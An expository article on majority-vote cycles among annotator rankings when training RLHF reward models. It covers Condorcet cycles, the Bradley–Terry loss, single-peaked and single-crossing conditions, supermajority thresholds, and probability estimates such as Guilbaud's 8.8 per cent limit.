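# Majority-rule cycles and decisive voters when aggregating annotator preferences for reward models

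## Annotator rankings, majority votes and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare several responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score. The language model then trains to produce responses with high scores. Annotators often disagree, so their judgements have to be combined, and a majority vote is the obvious method. Voting theorists have known since the eighteenth century that majority votes over three or more options can form a cycle: most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No reward model can reproduce that result, because if it scores A above B and B above C, it must also score A above C.

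### Collecting the comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used a version of the procedure that has been widely copied. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled them into the dataset as separate items, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so the team kept all the pairs from each ranking together as one training item. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that averaging the loss over each ranking's pairs also stops prompts with more responses from dominating the training.

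Other teams ask annotators to compare pairs directly. In the chat system behind *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), built on Meta's Llama 3.1, annotators read a conversation and rank alternative replies in pairs by how engaging they are. Pairs are easier to judge than longer lists, but they reveal less about each annotator's preferences. An annotator who ranks nine responses provides 36 pairwise preferences that are consistent with one another, while one who sees a single pair provides only one preference.

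A majority vote also requires several people to annotate the same item, which is less common than one might expect. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses one dataset with four annotators per comparison and another with three to five, but it also uses one whose makers originally gave most comparisons to a single labeler. The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each.

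Annotators who label the same comparisons often disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. If every pair of responses had split them in the same proportion, that rate would mean roughly 84 per cent preferred one response and 16 per cent the other. Real pairs surely vary, from nearly unanimous to almost even, and the close ones matter most for what follows.

### From comparisons to a score

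A reward model is a function $r$ that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one real number. OpenAI built one from a 6-billion-parameter language model by removing the final layer, which produces words, and training the rest to output a score.

The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, written $y \succ y'$, as a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

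$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

When the reward model gives two responses equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88 per cent chance. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

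To fit the scores, training minimises the logistic loss over all comparisons, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the other:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\Big)$$

The loss on a comparison is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the label, assuming the Bradley–Terry formula is true. That is a strong assumption because it treats annotators as interchangeable and real conflict between them as noise around a single shared opinion, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

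The language model then trains against the score. Write $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the version it started from. Averaged over prompts, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards high-scoring responses. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the old model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Developers can also use reward scores to select training data. *CharacterFlywheel* has a model write several candidate replies to a prompt, keeps the highest-scoring one if it clears a threshold, and trains on the kept replies.

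The same team also trains a second kind of preference model, which takes two responses together and outputs which is better. This design doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking, so the model could rank A above B, B above C and C above A. But the team uses it only for evaluation. The scores that guide reinforcement learning come from the model that rates each response alone.

### A circle from three consistent annotators

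Some developers include every individual label in the reward model's loss. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers first reduce the labels on each pair of responses to a majority vote and discard the size of the split. Voting theory has exact terms for this, with annotators as voters and responses as candidates.

Let $m$ annotators each rank the same $n$ responses from best to worst, without ties. The list of their rankings is called a profile. One response beats another if more than half of the annotators prefer it, and these pairwise results form the majority relation. A response that beats every other response is a Condorcet winner. A majority cycle is a sequence of responses in which each beats the next and the last beats the first.

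The smallest majority cycle has three annotators and three responses. Condorcet published the voting version in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with it.

| Annotator | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ≻ B ≻ C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B ≻ C ≻ A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C ≻ A ≻ B | A | C | C |
| Majority | no ranking | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

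The cycle comes from counting the annotators' votes pair by pair, not from misread prompts or random clicks. Each annotator's labels are consistent, so checking them one person at a time would find no contradictions.

Scores fit this profile badly under the Bradley–Terry formula. A two-to-one majority corresponds to a lead in score of log 2, about 0.69. If A leads B by 0.69 and B leads C by 0.69, then A leads C by 1.39. The formula then predicts that 80 per cent of annotators prefer A to C, but only a third do in the table.

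If each annotator has a consistent ranking, the majorities in a cycle cannot all be large. An annotator can agree with at most two of the three verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because agreeing with all three would make their own ranking circular. So when the same annotators judge all three pairs, the three majorities average at most two thirds, which rules out a cycle with three majorities of 84 per cent.

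Requiring each annotator's ranking to be consistent does not limit which response can win each pair by majority vote. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) cites a theorem that David McGarvey published in 1953, which states that for any choice of a winner in every pair of responses, some odd-numbered group of annotators with consistent rankings will produce exactly those winners.

A group can have a favourite response even when its majority preferences contain a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give an example with four responses. The first beats the second with 51 per cent, the second beats the third with 51 per cent, and the third beats the first with 54 per cent. The fourth beats all three, with 53, 52 and 51 per cent. The fourth is therefore clearly the best response, but no set of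 scores for all four can match every majority preference, because the first three form a cycle.

### When a score can match every majority

Liu and colleagues say that a reward model captures the annotators' preferences if $r(y) > r(y')$ whenever more than half of the annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$. They proved that if no pair of responses is tied, which an odd number of annotators guarantees, some reward score captures the preferences if and only if the majority relation contains no cycle.

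If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no score can match these results, because it would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, and no number is greater than itself. The same is true of longer cycles.

For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. Start from any response and move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. The walk can never come back to a response it has already visited, since that would close a cycle, and there are only $n$ responses, so it must stop. It stops at a response that nothing beats, which without ties is a Condorcet winner. Give that response the score $n$ and set it aside. The remaining responses contain no cycle either, so the same walk finds a winner among them, which gets $n-1$. Carry on down to 1. Each response beats everything that was still in play when it got its score, so the scores agree with every majority. (Liu and colleagues'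 own proof strings all the responses into one path in which each beats the next, and arrives at the same order.)

The condition is deliberately weak. It requires only that the score order each pair correctly, and it ignores the percentages, which the Bradley–Terry model is also fitted to match. This makes the negative half of the theorem strong, because a cycle rules out every reward score, whatever formula links scores to votes. The positive half establishes only that a matching score exists, not that training on the labels will find it.

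When the majority relation has no ties, checking every set of three responses is enough to detect a cycle, because a relation that contains any cycle also contains a cycle of three. For example, consider a cycle of four in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If D beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle of three, and if B beats D, then A, B and D do. The general proof takes a shortest cycle, $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_r$, and supposes that $r$ is more than three. If $y_r$ beat $y_2$, dropping $y_1$ would leave a shorter cycle, which is impossible. So $y_2$ beats $y_r$, and $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_r$ form a cycle of three. This is also shorter than the original cycle, so $r$ must be three. A slate of nine responses has 84 triples, which a computer can check almost instantly.

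This shortcut can fail when majority votes tie. Suppose four annotators rank four responses A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, C ≻ D ≻ A ≻ B and D ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 3 to 1, while A ties with C and B ties with D. These votes form a cycle of four but no cycle of three, so checking only triples would miss it. Some datasets do have four annotators per comparison. Using an odd number of annotators avoids the problem.

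### Decisive and pivotal annotators

Voting theory has two definitions of a group whose preference prevails when annotators disagree. Grossi defines a coalition of voters as decisive for A over B if the collective result ranks A above B whenever all its members do, regardless of how everyone else ranks them. A coalition that is decisive for every pair is simply called decisive, and a decisive voter is a decisive coalition with one member. The concept comes from Kenneth Arrow. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) credits Amartya Sen with a weaker version, the "almost decisive" coalition, whose preference is only guaranteed to prevail when everyone outside it holds the opposite view.

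Whether a voter is decisive depends on the rule for combining votes. Under majority rule, any group of more than half the annotators is decisive, and with three or more annotators no individual is. If each comparison goes to only one labeler, that labeler is decisive for it, however many others worked on the project. By Arrow's theorem, any rule that always turns rankings of three or more options into a collective order, and meets a few mild conditions, makes a single voter decisive over every pair of options.

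A pivotal annotator has much less power than a decisive one. Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, calls a voter pivotal for a pair in a given profile if, with everyone else's ranking held fixed, the collective preference on that pair follows this voter's preference in either direction. In the three-annotator circle, annotators 1 and 3 carry A over B by 2 to 1. Either of them could reverse the result by switching, so both are pivotal on that pair, and annotator 2 is not. Across the three pairs, each annotator is pivotal on two and decisive on none. An annotator is pivotal only because of how the others voted, and can stop being pivotal when one of them changes their vote.

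### The order of the work

Combining annotators' judgements, or checking how somebody else combined them, involves these ideas in a particular order. The question put to the annotators comes first, before any labelling starts, because some questions can't produce a majority cycle. If this one can, the next step is to estimate how likely a cycle is, given the number of annotators and responses and how similarly the annotators think. Then come the instructions, which can push all the annotators in the same direction. Once the labels are in, someone has to test them for cycles and find out which annotators decided the result. These checks have to come before training, because a trained reward model always scores the responses in a single order, whether or not the majority votes did.

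## Deciding whether the task rules out majority cycles

Some labelling tasks cannot produce a majority cycle, because the rankings that a cycle needs never occur together. Since the 1940s, voting theorists have found several conditions on a profile that rule out cycles. Before paying for labels, someone planning a task can often judge from the question and the responses whether one of these conditions is likely to hold.

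### Responses on one line

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the maximum dose of a painkiller, and annotators rank three responses: a full answer, the same answer with a warning, and a refusal. The responses differ only in how cautious they are, so they lie on a line with the answer that includes a warning in the middle. An annotator who ranks the full answer first will probably rank the refusal last, since it is furthest from what they wanted.

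Preferences are single-peaked when there is one such line on which every annotator likes a response less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The condition doesn't restrict how an annotator compares two responses on opposite sides of the favourite, so someone who likes the warning best can put either the full answer or the refusal second. The condition allows four of the six possible rankings.

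| Ranking | Single-peaked? | Annotators in the example |
|---|---|---|
| full ≻ warning ≻ refusal | yes | 2 |
| warning ≻ full ≻ refusal | yes | 0 |
| warning ≻ refusal ≻ full | yes | 1 |
| refusal ≻ warning ≻ full | yes | 2 |
| full ≻ refusal ≻ warning | no | 0 |
| refusal ≻ full ≻ warning | no | 0 |

Both excluded rankings put the warning last, so the annotator prefers the responses on both sides to the one in between. In *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) call this pattern a valley and prove that a ranking is single-peaked on a line exactly when it has no valley on that line.

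The five annotators in the table prefer the warning to the full answer, the warning to the refusal, and the refusal to the full answer, each by 3 to 2. The majority order is therefore warning, refusal, full answer. Only one annotator ranked the warning first, and counting only first choices would have left the full answer and the refusal tied for the lead.

The warning wins because it is the median annotator's favourite. The five annotators' favourites, in order, are full, full, warning, refusal and refusal, so the third annotator is the median. Duncan Black published the general result in 1948. Vlek, in *Duncan Black*, describes a committee that votes on each motion against every other and adopts the median motion if all its members have single-peaked preferences.

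To prove this, suppose the number of annotators is odd and let C be the median annotator's favourite response. Every annotator whose favourite is C or lies to its right prefers C to any response on its left, because C is closer to their favourite on the same side. This group includes the median annotator and everyone to their right, so it is a majority. The same argument works for responses to the right of C, so C is a Condorcet winner. The responses left after removing C still lie on a line, so they have a Condorcet winner too, and repeating this gives the full majority order.

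The overall winner depends only on the annotators' favourites. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, use this fact to defend choosing the median when nobody has recorded the rest of the rankings. A developer who trusted the line could ask each annotator only for a favourite, though the rest of the majority order would remain unknown. An annotator on the cautious side of the median cannot make the winner more cautious by claiming a more extreme favourite.

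Majority votes can tie when the number of annotators is even. If two annotators rank warning ≻ full ≻ refusal and two rank refusal ≻ warning ≻ full, all four prefer the warning to the full answer, but the refusal ties with both. Ties like these prevent a complete order, but they don't create a cycle, so a score can still match every strict majority.

Single-peakedness becomes much harder to satisfy as responses are added. With n responses, only 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the n! rankings fit a given line. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, calculate that this share is 67 per cent for three options, 13 per cent for five and 1 per cent for seven. For nine responses, it is 256 of 362,880 rankings. Even with three, a plausible annotator breaks the pattern if they find warnings patronising but would accept either a straight answer or an honest refusal.

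### A position that no response takes

*A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (Sen, 1966) gives a more general condition, called value restriction, that does not require a line. A profile satisfies it if every set of three responses includes one that no annotator ranks first of the three, one that no annotator ranks in the middle, or one that no annotator ranks last.

Single-peaked preferences are the "never last" case, since nobody puts the middle response of three at the bottom. Sen's theorem also covers two conditions from Ken-Ichi Inada. Under single-caved preferences, each annotator has a least favourite point on the line and prefers responses further from it, so the middle response is never first. Under Inada's other condition, the options separate into two groups. In the painkiller example, annotators might first decide whether the chatbot should answer at all. Those who think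 it should put both answers above the refusal, and the others put the refusal above both, so the refusal is never in the middle. This condition allows refusal ≻ full ≻ warning, the ranking of a cautious annotator who dislikes warnings.

To see why a missing position prevents a cycle, sort the six rankings of A, B and C into two sets:

- A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A, C ≻ A ≻ B
- A ≻ C ≻ B, C ≻ B ≻ A, B ≻ A ≻ C

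Within each set, every response comes first once, second once and last once. If nobody ranks B last, for example, one ranking in each set goes unused.

A majority cycle can occur only if annotators hold all three rankings in one of the two sets. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. More than half of the annotators prefer A to B and more than half prefer B to C, so at least one annotator belongs to both majorities and ranks A ≻ B ≻ C. By the same reasoning, at least one ranks B ≻ C ≻ A and at least one ranks C ≻ A ≻ B, which completes the first set. A cycle in the other direction requires all three rankings in the second set (A ≻ C ≻ B, C ≻ B ≻ A and B ≻ A ≻ C).

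This argument still holds when there are ties, because a group of exactly half the annotators must overlap with a group of more than half. So if A beats B and B beats C, value restriction forces A to beat C outright, and no cycle of any length can form, whether the number of annotators is odd or even. An odd number also gives every pair a winner, which makes the order complete.

A weaker limit on the available rankings would not rule out cycles. Elkind and colleagues show that if annotators can choose freely from a list that contains one of the two complete sets, some odd-sized panel of three or more will produce a cycle. This happens when nearly half the annotators choose one ranking in the set, nearly half choose another, and a single annotator chooses the third.

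However, a profile can violate Sen's condition and still have a consistent majority order. If two more annotators who rank C ≻ A ≻ B are added to the three-annotator cycle, three of the five share that ranking, so it is the majority order. *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* (2005) includes an exact condition for avoiding cycles, which is looser than Sen's, but suggests that finding an appealing general condition between the two is unlikely.

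### Annotators on one line

In some tasks, the annotators have a more natural order than the responses do. Preferences are single-crossing if the annotators can be ordered so that, for every pair of responses, preference switches at most once along the order. With annotators ordered from least to most strict, this means that if one prefers the stricter of two responses, every stricter annotator does too.

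Economists apply the single-crossing condition to votes on income tax, where a voter who prefers the higher of two rates can expect poorer voters to agree. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, found that several separately published conditions for stable majority voting imply single-crossing or are equivalent to it.

With single-crossing preferences, the median annotator's whole ranking is the majority ranking, which single-peaked preferences do not guarantee. Suppose there are 2k − 1 annotators and the median, number k, prefers A to B. Preference on that pair switches at most once along the line, so on at least one side of the median, all k − 1 annotators also prefer A. Together with the median, they cast k votes for A, which is a majority. The same argument applies to every pair. Elkind and colleagues credit this "representative voter theorem" to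 Paul Rothstein, who published it in 1991. With an even number of annotators, two are in the middle, and a majority exists only on the pairs where those two agree.

Single-peaked preferences guarantee only that the median annotator's favourite comes top. With three responses the difference doesn't show, because the four single-peaked rankings in the table above, taken in that order, are also single-crossing. It can appear with four. This example, adapted from Elkind and colleagues, adds a partial answer between the warning and the refusal:

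| Annotator | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | full ≻ warning ≻ partial ≻ refusal |
| 2 | warning ≻ partial ≻ refusal ≻ full |
| 3 | partial ≻ warning ≻ full ≻ refusal |
| Majority | warning ≻ partial ≻ full ≻ refusal |

Annotator 2's favourite, the warning, is the median favourite and wins the majority vote. But the other two annotators outvote annotator 2 on whether the full answer is better than the refusal, and no annotator's ranking matches the majority's.

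Preferences can also be single-crossing without being single-peaked. Suppose three annotators rank full ≻ warning ≻ refusal, refusal ≻ full ≻ warning, and refusal ≻ warning ≻ full. Each response comes last once, so no ordering of the responses makes these preferences single-peaked. They are single-crossing because the preference between any two responses changes only once from the first annotator to the third, and the majority ranking is the same as the second annotator's.

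Elkind and colleagues also give the largest number of different rankings that a profile can contain under each condition:

| Responses | All rankings | Single-peaked | Single-crossing | Value-restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 11 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 16 | 45 |

The majority result matches the median annotator's preference on every pair, but this match depends on the other annotators' preferences, so the median annotator is not a decisive voter. In the five-annotator example, the median annotator ranks warning ≻ refusal ≻ full. The other four split 2 to 2 on every pair, so this annotator is pivotal on all three. If one of the two annotators who rank refusal first switches to full ≻ warning ≻ refusal, three of the five hold that ranking, and it becomes the majority order. The former median annotator then loses on two of the three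 pairs without having changed any preference.

Combining separate pools of annotators can also remove the guarantee against cycles, even when each pool is single-crossing. Any two annotators are single-crossing, so the three-annotator cycle can arise from combining a pool of two with a pool of one. De Donder gives extra conditions under which several single-crossing groups of voters, taken together, still have a Condorcet winner and no cycle.

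### Testing rankings for a common line

Computers can test all three conditions quickly if every annotator has ranked the same responses. When each pair of responses goes to different annotators, there are no individual rankings to test.

One test for single-peakedness starts by listing every response that some annotator ranks last. Only the two ends of a line can come last, so if the list has three or more responses, the profile isn't single-peaked. Otherwise, the test puts the last-ranked responses at the ends, removes them, and checks which of the remaining ones come last. As it works inwards, an annotator's ranking sometimes forces a response to one side. If two annotators force it to opposite sides, no suitable line exists. Elkind and colleagues give a version whose running time grows in proportion to the number of annotators times the number of responses.

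To test for single-crossing preferences, the analyst places one annotator first and sorts the others by the number of response pairs on which they disagree with that annotator. The preferences are single-crossing if, along this order, the preference between any two responses switches at most once. If the check fails for every choice of first annotator, no order works. Value restriction is even simpler to test, since it only requires checking each set of three responses.

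If the complete rankings are already available, though, counting the majorities shows whether that batch contains a cycle. Testing for structure is more useful in a pilot study, as evidence about rankings not yet collected. A tiny pilot passes too easily, because a cycle needs three different rankings and so any two annotators satisfy value restriction. Finding that the same line fits the rankings across many prompts and a larger panel would be much better evidence.

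Rankings rarely fit a line exactly. PrefLib, a widely used library of preference data, contains no single-peaked profile of complete rankings without ties, according to Elkind and colleagues. It is more practical to ask how many annotators someone would have to drop to make a profile single-peaked. If the line is known, such as caution, this is the number of annotators whose rankings have a valley along it. If the line is unknown, finding the smallest number is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. But slates of responses are small, and a computer can try all 181,440 possible lines for nine responses, counting each line and its reverse as one.

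### When some annotators do not fit

A single exception can be enough to cause a cycle. Feld and Grofman give a construction that works for any odd panel. With 101 annotators and the three painkiller responses, it looks like this:

| Ranking | Annotators |
|---|---|
| full ≻ warning ≻ refusal | 50 |
| warning ≻ refusal ≻ full | 50 |
| refusal ≻ full ≻ warning | 1 |

Only the last annotator's ranking has a valley. Yet the full answer beats the warning by 51 to 50, the warning beats the refusal by 100 to 1, and the refusal beats the full answer by 51 to 50. A majority cycle can therefore occur even when 99 per cent of annotators have single-peaked preferences.

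Partial agreement on a common line makes a cycle less likely in many circumstances. In 1969 the political scientist Richard Niemi simulated voters ranking three options under impartial culture, which makes all six rankings equally likely. The larger the share of a group's rankings that fitted a common line, the more often its majority order was consistent. For a given share, larger groups were more likely to have a consistent order, with the probability approaching certainty. Feld and Grofman point out that the share needed for this in a large group is only just above two thirds, which is the share chance alone would produce for any given line.

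They explain this by cancelling opposite rankings. An annotator who ranks A ≻ B ≻ C and one who ranks C ≻ B ≻ A disagree on every pair, so removing both leaves every margin unchanged. The six possible rankings of three responses form three such opposite pairs, and after cancelling, at most one ranking from each pair has any annotators left. A cycle occurs only if the three remaining rankings form one of the complete sets described above and none has more annotators than the other two combined. In the 101-annotator example, nothing cancels, and the counts are 50, 50 and 1. If one annotator moved from the second ranking to the first, the counts would become 51, 49 and 1, and the cycle would disappear.

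So rankings that don't fit the line do little harm if their opposites are about as common. Feld and Grofman add that if most of a large electorate ranks at random, even a very small group with a shared line can determine a consistent order for everyone. This is less reassuring for a typical annotation panel, because random votes cancel less completely in small groups. When m annotators choose between two responses at random, the gap between the two sides is typically around √m votes. That is 100 votes out of 10,000, but about 3 out of 10, which could easily outweigh a coherent minority of one or two. Annotators who disagree with the line may also share some other view, and then their rankings won't cancel. Feld and Grofman acknowledge that several small groups, each with its own line, would not guarantee a consistent order.

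### More than one quality

Annotators usually care about several qualities at once, but caring about two qualities doesn't always lead to majority cycles. Suppose all annotators score responses by a weighted average of accuracy and clarity, and differ only in how much weight they give to accuracy. The difference between any two responses' scores changes linearly as that weight rises, so it crosses zero at most once. The annotators are therefore single-crossing when ordered by that weight, and an odd number of them will have a consistent majority order.

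A third quality breaks this. Suppose three responses have the following scores, where higher is better:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An annotator who cares mainly about helpfulness ranks A ≻ B ≻ C. One who cares mainly about harmlessness ranks B ≻ C ≻ A, and one who cares mainly about honesty ranks C ≻ A ≻ B. The three annotators agree on every score in the table, but their majority preferences form a cycle.

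Two qualities are enough for a cycle if annotators want a particular amount of each rather than as much as possible. Suppose the axes are caution and length, with responses A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (2, 3), and each annotator ranks the responses by closeness to their ideal point. Annotators with ideals at (1, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) then rank them A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B, respectively.

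Extending single-peakedness to several dimensions doesn't restore the guarantee against majority cycles. Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile with up to four responses satisfies a two-dimensional version of the condition, and every profile with up to sixteen satisfies a three-dimensional one, so these versions can't rule out a cycle at those sizes.

Charles Plott found in 1967 that when options vary along several dimensions, an option that no majority wants to replace normally exists only if the voters' ideal points balance in opposite directions around it. Almost any small change upsets that balance. In 1976 Richard McKelvey showed that without such an option, a chain of majority votes can usually lead from any point in the space to any other. Both results assume that every point in the space is a possible option. Annotators see only a few responses, so a cycle among those responses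 is possible but not certain. Feld and Grofman cite both results among the theoretical reasons to expect cycles everywhere, but note that observers of real committees rarely find any.

A developer could ask about one quality at a time, or write instructions that give annotators a single dimension to judge by. If the developer asks separate questions, the answers still have to be combined. A Stanford textbook chapter, *Aggregation*, explains that judging each criterion independently works if preferences are separable, meaning that an annotator's view of one quality doesn't depend on the others. Preferences often aren't separable. For example, a very helpful response may carry some risk of harm, and how much risk an annotator will accept can depend on how helpful the response is.

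### Requiring more than a simple majority

A higher voting threshold can rule out cycles without any assumption about the annotators' preferences. With n responses, no cycle can have every step won by more than (n − 1)/n of the votes. In a cycle of k responses, each annotator can agree with at most k − 1 steps, so the winning shares average at most (k − 1)/k, which is two thirds for a cycle of three. Since k is no larger than n, at least one step has a share of (n − 1)/n or less.

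The limit is two thirds for three responses, three quarters for four and eight ninths for nine. It cannot be any lower because, as MacIver's *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* points out, n annotators whose rankings of n responses are rotations of one another produce a cycle in which each response beats the next with exactly (n − 1)/n of the votes.

A developer applying the rule would keep only the pairs whose majority exceeds the limit and treat the rest as undecided. The remaining pairs contain no cycle, so some score matches them all. But the rule can discard many labels. If five annotators rank three responses, a pair is kept only when they split at least 4 to 1. With nine responses, they would have to be unanimous. The agreement between OpenAI's contractors implies a typical majority of about 84 per cent, which would pass with five responses but not with nine. The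 discarded pairs are also the most disputed ones, where a developer may most want an answer.

A lower threshold may be enough in practice. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which the average voter's favourite is unbeatable under a 64 per cent majority rule, even when the options differ in several dimensions. There could still be cycles among the other options. MacIver simulated elections in which every possible division of voters among the rankings was equally likely. About 6 per cent of three-candidate elections had a cycle, and a 59 per cent threshold reduced that to fewer than one in a thousand. For four candidates, 57 per cent was enough. MacIver warns that real populations don't follow that uniform distribution, so whether these lower thresholds are enough depends on how annotators' rankings are distributed, while (n − 1)/n works for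 any panel.

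## Estimating the chance of a cycle when annotators rank independently

When nothing about the task rules out a majority cycle, estimating the chance of one requires an assumption about how often each ranking occurs. The standard models also assume that annotators rank independently, so they don't fit annotators who influence one another.

### All rankings equally likely

The usual starting point is impartial culture, a model in which each annotator independently draws one of the n! rankings of n responses uniformly at random. It describes a set of responses in which none is better than any other.

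With three annotators and three responses, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely profiles. A cycle occurs only when each annotator holds a different ranking from the same one of the two complete sets described above. Three annotators can divide the three rankings in a set among themselves in 6 ways, and there are two sets, so 12 profiles contain a cycle. The chance is 12/216, or about 5.6 per cent.

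Cycles are slightly more likely with larger panels. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) collects figures from earlier work that give the chance as 6.9 per cent with five annotators, 7.5 per cent with seven and 8.2 per cent with fifteen. The chance levels off at about 8.8 per cent, a limit that G. T. Guilbaud calculated in 1952.

### Guilbaud's limit, step by step

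Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, derives the limit by encoding each ranking as three values. Let x be +1 if an annotator prefers A to B and −1 if not. Define y the same way for B over C, and z for C over A. The three values can't all be equal, because the preferences would then be circular. That leaves six combinations, one for each ranking.

| Ranking | x (A over B) | y (B over C) | z (C over A) | x times y |
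|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| A ≻ C ≻ B | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| B ≻ A ≻ C | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column averages (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. Since x and y each have mean 0 and variance 1, this is also their correlation. An annotator who prefers A to B has a one-in-three chance of preferring B to C, because B has lost one comparison. The other two pairs of comparisons have the same correlation.

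Now let X, Y and Z be the majority's answers to the same three questions, with an odd number of annotators. A cycle occurs exactly when all three are equal. The expression (1 + XY + YZ + ZX)/4 equals 1 in that case. If one answer differs from the other two, two of the products are −1 and one is +1, so the expression equals 0. Its average is therefore the chance of a cycle, and because the three products have the same average,

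$$P(\text{cycle}) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(1 + 3\,\mathbb{E}[XY]\big)$$

What remains is the average of XY. X is the sign of the sum of all the annotators' x values, and Y is the sign of the sum of their y values. By the central limit theorem, these two sums come to behave like a pair of normal variables as the panel grows, and they keep the correlation of −1/3. Two normal variables centred on zero with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. The angle whose cosine is −1/3 is 109.5 degrees, so the two majority answers differ with probability 109.5/180, or 60.8 per cent, and agree with probability 39.2 per cent. The average of XY is then 0.392 − 0.608 = −0.216, and

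$$P(\text{cycle}) \to 1 - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arccos\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.088$$

The formula with XY also works for small panels. With one annotator, the average of XY is −1/3 and the chance of a cycle is zero, as it must be. With three annotators, the average is −7/27, which gives 12/216 again. Cycles become possible because majority voting weakens the correlation between comparisons.

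If a different set of annotators judges each pair, the majority answers for the three pairs are independent. When the responses are equally good, each answer is a coin toss. Two of the eight possible combinations are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is 25 per cent, whether each pair gets one label or 101. J.-M. Blin studied a model of this kind in 1973. Liu and colleagues find it unrealistic because it doesn't require any individual to have a consistent ranking. But it fits a dataset in which nobody judges more than one pair from a slate. A developer who relied on Guilbaud's figure for such a dataset would expect far too few cycles.

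### Two variants

Letting annotators declare ties makes cycles rarer. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, cite a 1995 simulation with three options and 1,000,001 voters. The chance of a cycle fell from 8.8 per cent without ties to 5.6 per cent when each voter was equally likely to hold any ranking, with or without ties.

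The other variant makes every division of the annotators among the six rankings equally likely, as in MacIver's simulations. Three annotators can divide in 56 ways, of which 2 produce a cycle, so the chance is 3.6 per cent. According to Tsetlin and colleagues, the chance for very large panels is 1/16, or 6.25 per cent.

Cycles have different causes in these two models of a large panel. Under impartial culture, the wider population splits evenly on every pair, so a cycle arises only from the chance selection of annotators. When all vote shares are equally likely, the population itself can lean any way, and one in sixteen possible populations has a majority cycle. Hiring more annotators from one of those populations would only confirm the cycle.

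### More than three responses

Under impartial culture, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as responses are added. These are Harrison-Trainor's figures for the chance that one exists, in per cent:

| Annotators | 3 responses | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 79.8 | 76.1 | 72.9 |
| 5 | 93.1 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 66.6 |
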